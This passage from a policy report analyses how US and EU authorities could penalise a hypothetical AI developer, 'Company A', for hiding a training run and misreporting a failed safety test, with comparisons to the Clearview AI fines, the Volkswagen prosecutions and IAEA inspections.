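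The FTC won a $1.27 billion order against Scott Tucker, whose companies made short-term loans on misleading terms. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the order in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* because the statute the agency had used mentions only injunctions. The FTC can still obtain refunds, but it first has to win an administrative order against the company and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Reporting a failed safety test as a pass would probably meet that standard, but customers could wait years for their money.

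A June 2026 Supreme Court ruling made it easier for the SEC to recover wrongdoers' profits. Ongkaruck Sripetch, who manipulated the prices of cheap shares, had objected to a demand for $4.1 million because the SEC had not shown that his victims lost money. The Court ruled against him because the remedy depends on the wrongdoer's gain, according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court clarifies agency powers in pair of new rulings* (2026). The ruling could matter for a fast-growing AI developer whose investors have made money despite its lies.

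### Free-speech challenges to disclosure duties

A developer could also argue that SB 53 violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. In *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisement, the Supreme Court let states require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services. Courts are much stricter when a law makes a company give its opinion.

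In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of two state laws on free-speech grounds. One required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The other required online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content. xAI has since made a free-speech argument against a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

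SB 53's duty to summarise assessments of catastrophic risk is somewhat like the duty to assess risks to children. A developer could argue that "catastrophic risk" is a matter of opinion and that the state is forcing it to criticise its own product. California's best reply is that the blocked laws concerned what people may say and read online, whereas SB 53 concerns physical harm and cyberattacks. The state also lets developers choose their own tests and report the results. A duty to report a developer's conclusions is more open to challenge than a duty to report facts such as the amount of computation used, the date of a test and its score, so legislators would be safer requiring the raw results.

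Company A would gain little even if it won, because the state could still use the Unfair Competition Law to punish the false claim that the model passed.

### Clearview AI and the fines it never paid

Clearview AI, a New York company, collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sold police forces a tool for searching them. noyb, an Austrian privacy group, counts roughly €100 million in fines against Clearview from French, Greek, Italian and Dutch authorities. Clearview ignored the authorities' decisions and did not challenge them in court.

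Further penalties made no difference. Fortune (2024) reports that France fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 and fined it again in 2023. The Dutch regulator then fined the company €30.5 million and issued four orders to stop the violations (Library of Congress, *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU's General Data Protection Regulation*, 2024). The regulator treated Clearview's persistence after earlier sanctions as a sign that the company was breaking the law deliberately. Clearview called the Dutch decision "unenforceable", according to Tech Monitor.

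It may be right about that. Clearview has no European office or assets to seize, and American courts generally refuse to collect another government's fines. In Britain, the one country where Clearview appealed, the case has lasted more than four years. The regulator, the ICO, fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal confirmed only in October 2025 that British data protection law covered Clearview. In December it let the company appeal again, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Slaughter and May, a law firm, suggests that the regulator has settled other recent cases to avoid such costly appeals.

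Company A has much more to lose in Europe than Clearview. Suppose it makes a quarter of its sales there, or 5 billion a year, and keeps a fifth of that as profit. A fine of 400 million would be less than five months of its European profits, so paying would be far cheaper than leaving. Courts in EU countries could also seize money that European customers owed it. A developer that publishes its weights for free and has no paying customers in Europe would be much closer to Clearview's position.

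### Other ways to put pressure on a developer

When a company will not pay a penalty, authorities can restrict its business or pursue its managers. The table shows which of these measures the law already allows when an AI developer has hidden a training run or lied about a test.

| Measure | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Market access | Yes. The Commission can ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model where this is necessary and appropriate. | Partly. A California judge can restrict unlawful practices, but no federal agency has a general power to block models. |
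| Local representative | Yes. Most foreign developers must appoint one, but the Commission cannot fine the representative for the developer's breach. | SB 53 has no such requirement. |
| Cloud and chip supply | The AI Act gives no power to cut it off. | Mainly against foreign developers, on grounds of national security or foreign policy. |
| Public contracts | Yes. Public buyers can exclude a company for grave professional misconduct. | Yes. Federal agencies can exclude a company for false statements or lack of business integrity. |
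| Individual managers | The AI Act's fines for these models apply only to the developer. National fraud laws may cover managers. | SB 53's penalties apply only to the developer. Fraud and false-statement laws may cover managers. |

Article 54 of the AI Act requires a developer based outside the EU to appoint a representative there before it releases a general-purpose model. Some open-source models are exempt. The representative must keep the technical documentation for ten years and answer the AI Office's questions. If the developer breaks its duties, the representative has to resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives the Commission someone to question in the EU, but only if the developer appoints a representative. Clearview has not named the one that European data protection law requires, according to Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*.

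The US Commerce Department can place foreign companies on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to them, including the chips a developer needs to train its next model. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department added the data-centre company Megaspeed and six others that month. The department also issued a rule that month to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in other countries. Neither measure was a penalty for hiding a training run, but a hidden run with military uses could give the department grounds to act.

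But export policy can change quickly. Licensing records released in November showed that the department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers by May, more than 17 times as many as Company A used. None had shipped by then. If governments want to penalize concealment by withholding chips, they should say in advance what a developer must disclose to regain access.

Exclusion from public contracts is easier to arrange, and in the United States it normally lasts up to three years. It has little effect on a company that sells mostly to private customers. A government that depends on the developer's model for defence may also be unwilling to exclude the developer.

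A company can shield its money from foreign penalties more easily than its managers, because managers travel. In 2017 American police arrested Oliver Schmidt, a German manager at Volkswagen, at Miami airport on his way home from a holiday. He pleaded guilty in the emissions fraud case and received seven years in prison. Prosecutors also charged Volkswagen's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, but he stayed in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

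European authorities are considering a similar approach to Clearview. Noyb has filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers under a national data protection law. The Dutch regulator said in 2024 that it would investigate whether it could fine Clearview's directors. According to Tech Monitor, the regulator considers directors liable if they know of a violation, have the authority to stop it and fail to do so. The AI Act has no equivalent rule for developers of general-purpose models, although one would work well in Company A's case. Such a rule would make a director liable for reading the failed result and letting the September answer go out, but would not reach an engineer who had no say.

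A presidential pardon can also undo the penalty for fraud. A jury convicted Trevor Milton, founder of the truck maker Nikola, of misleading investors about its technology, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025. A president cannot pardon state crimes, so a state case against a manager is less exposed to federal politics.

### Whether politicians will change the law first

The Trump administration has tried several ways to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

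In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which state AI laws would give way when they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel a state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The group has the stronger legal argument, because overriding a state law normally requires an act of Congress or a regulation Congress has authorised. SB 53 therefore remains in force.

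Pressure has worked better on state legislators. In February 2026, the White House called a Utah bill with the same 10^26 threshold as SB 53 "unfixable." The bill later died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

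Congress could override state laws directly. A House draft in June 2026 proposed doing so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

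The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are among SB 53's main subjects. After Democrats won both chambers in November, one of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues report that her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed by the end of the month.

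On 1 December, an industry representative, a privacy advocate and a Republican legislator from Utah were still arguing over whether Congress should set a single national standard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The new majorities are too small to settle the matter alone. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to proceed, and neither majority is large enough to override a presidential veto. A compromise is possible, but an enforcer should plan on the current laws lasting for some time.

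California should still seek a final judgment as early as it can. In *Governing Board v. Mann* (1977), the state's Supreme Court held that repealing a statute generally ends pending cases that rest only on it, unless legislators preserve them. A federal override could have the same effect. After Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the US Supreme Court stopped state prosecutions for earlier sit-ins at segregated lunch counters. The attorney general can reduce this risk by bringing a claim under the Unfair Competition Law as well as SB 53, because the FRONTIER Act preserves generally applicable laws.

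The White House has also tried voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord sets no penalty for breaking it, but if a company falsely advertised its compliance, an external auditor's papers could help prove the deception.

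European fines face pressure from Washington too. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 over its advertising business, Trump threatened a trade investigation. The Commission can best protect a fine on Company A by publishing detailed reasons and treating European developers the same way.

### Runs hidden in another country

Moving the chips abroad does not by itself exempt a company from the AI Act. If Company A had trained its model in the Gulf and released it in the EU, it would still have owed the Commission a notice. But the Commission would have found the run harder to prove, because it cannot search a foreign data centre without the host government's help.

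Penalties are harder to enforce when a foreign government conducts the training run. Courts generally give states immunity for official acts, and the AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military or national-security purposes. The remaining options are diplomacy, economic sanctions and treaties. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, contains no duty to declare training runs.

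Proposed treaties go much further. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), Miotti and Wasil suggest banning runs above an agreed size, protecting whistleblowers and negotiating the creation of an enforcement agency. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, published a more detailed draft in 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (Company A's run would be 200 times that), monitor runs from 10^22 FLOP and require registration of any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips. Inspectors could demand access to suspected undeclared sites.

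The usual model for such inspections is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors can uncover a lie from physical evidence. In 1992 North Korea claimed to have separated plutonium only once, but samples showed that it had done so several times. North Korea refused the IAEA's request to inspect two suspected waste sites. But proof of concealment has rarely led to quick sanctions.

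| Country | Evidence of concealment | IAEA board reports the case to the UN Security Council | UN sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 1992: samples contradict its declaration | April 1993 | October 2006, after a nuclear test |
| Iran | August 2002: exiles reveal secret sites | February 2006 | December 2006 |
| Syria | September 2007: Israel bombs a suspected reactor | June 2011 | None over the reactor |

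The agency treated South Korea more gently. In 2004 the country disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium and, decades earlier, had separated some plutonium. The board expressed serious concern but did not report South Korea to the Security Council, because it had cooperated and the quantities were small. An AI treaty could similarly allow leniency for early confession.

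These delays would be far more damaging with AI. More than four years passed between the revelations about Iran and the first sanctions, enough time for 13 training runs as long as Company A's 116-day run. An AI treaty would therefore need penalties, such as a halt to chip deliveries, that start automatically when a country refuses an inspection and can be lifted quickly if the suspicion proves wrong.

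Evidence of an AI training run is also easier to remove than evidence of nuclear work. Uranium particles can remain at a site years after a clean-up, whereas a data centre's operator can delete its logs and use the same chips for weather forecasts the next day. Inspectors can seal a container of plutonium, but a country that surrenders a model's weights may have kept a copy. AI inspectors have one advantage, because only a few companies can make advanced chips and sales records could show where to look.

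The nuclear system deals mainly with governments, but private companies train most large models. A government may truthfully say it knew nothing about a run on its territory, so a treaty would have to require it to investigate and punish the company. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, can both veto Security Council sanctions. A treaty that left punishment to the Council could therefore penalise a smaller country for a hidden run, but not the United States or China, the countries most able to carry one out.
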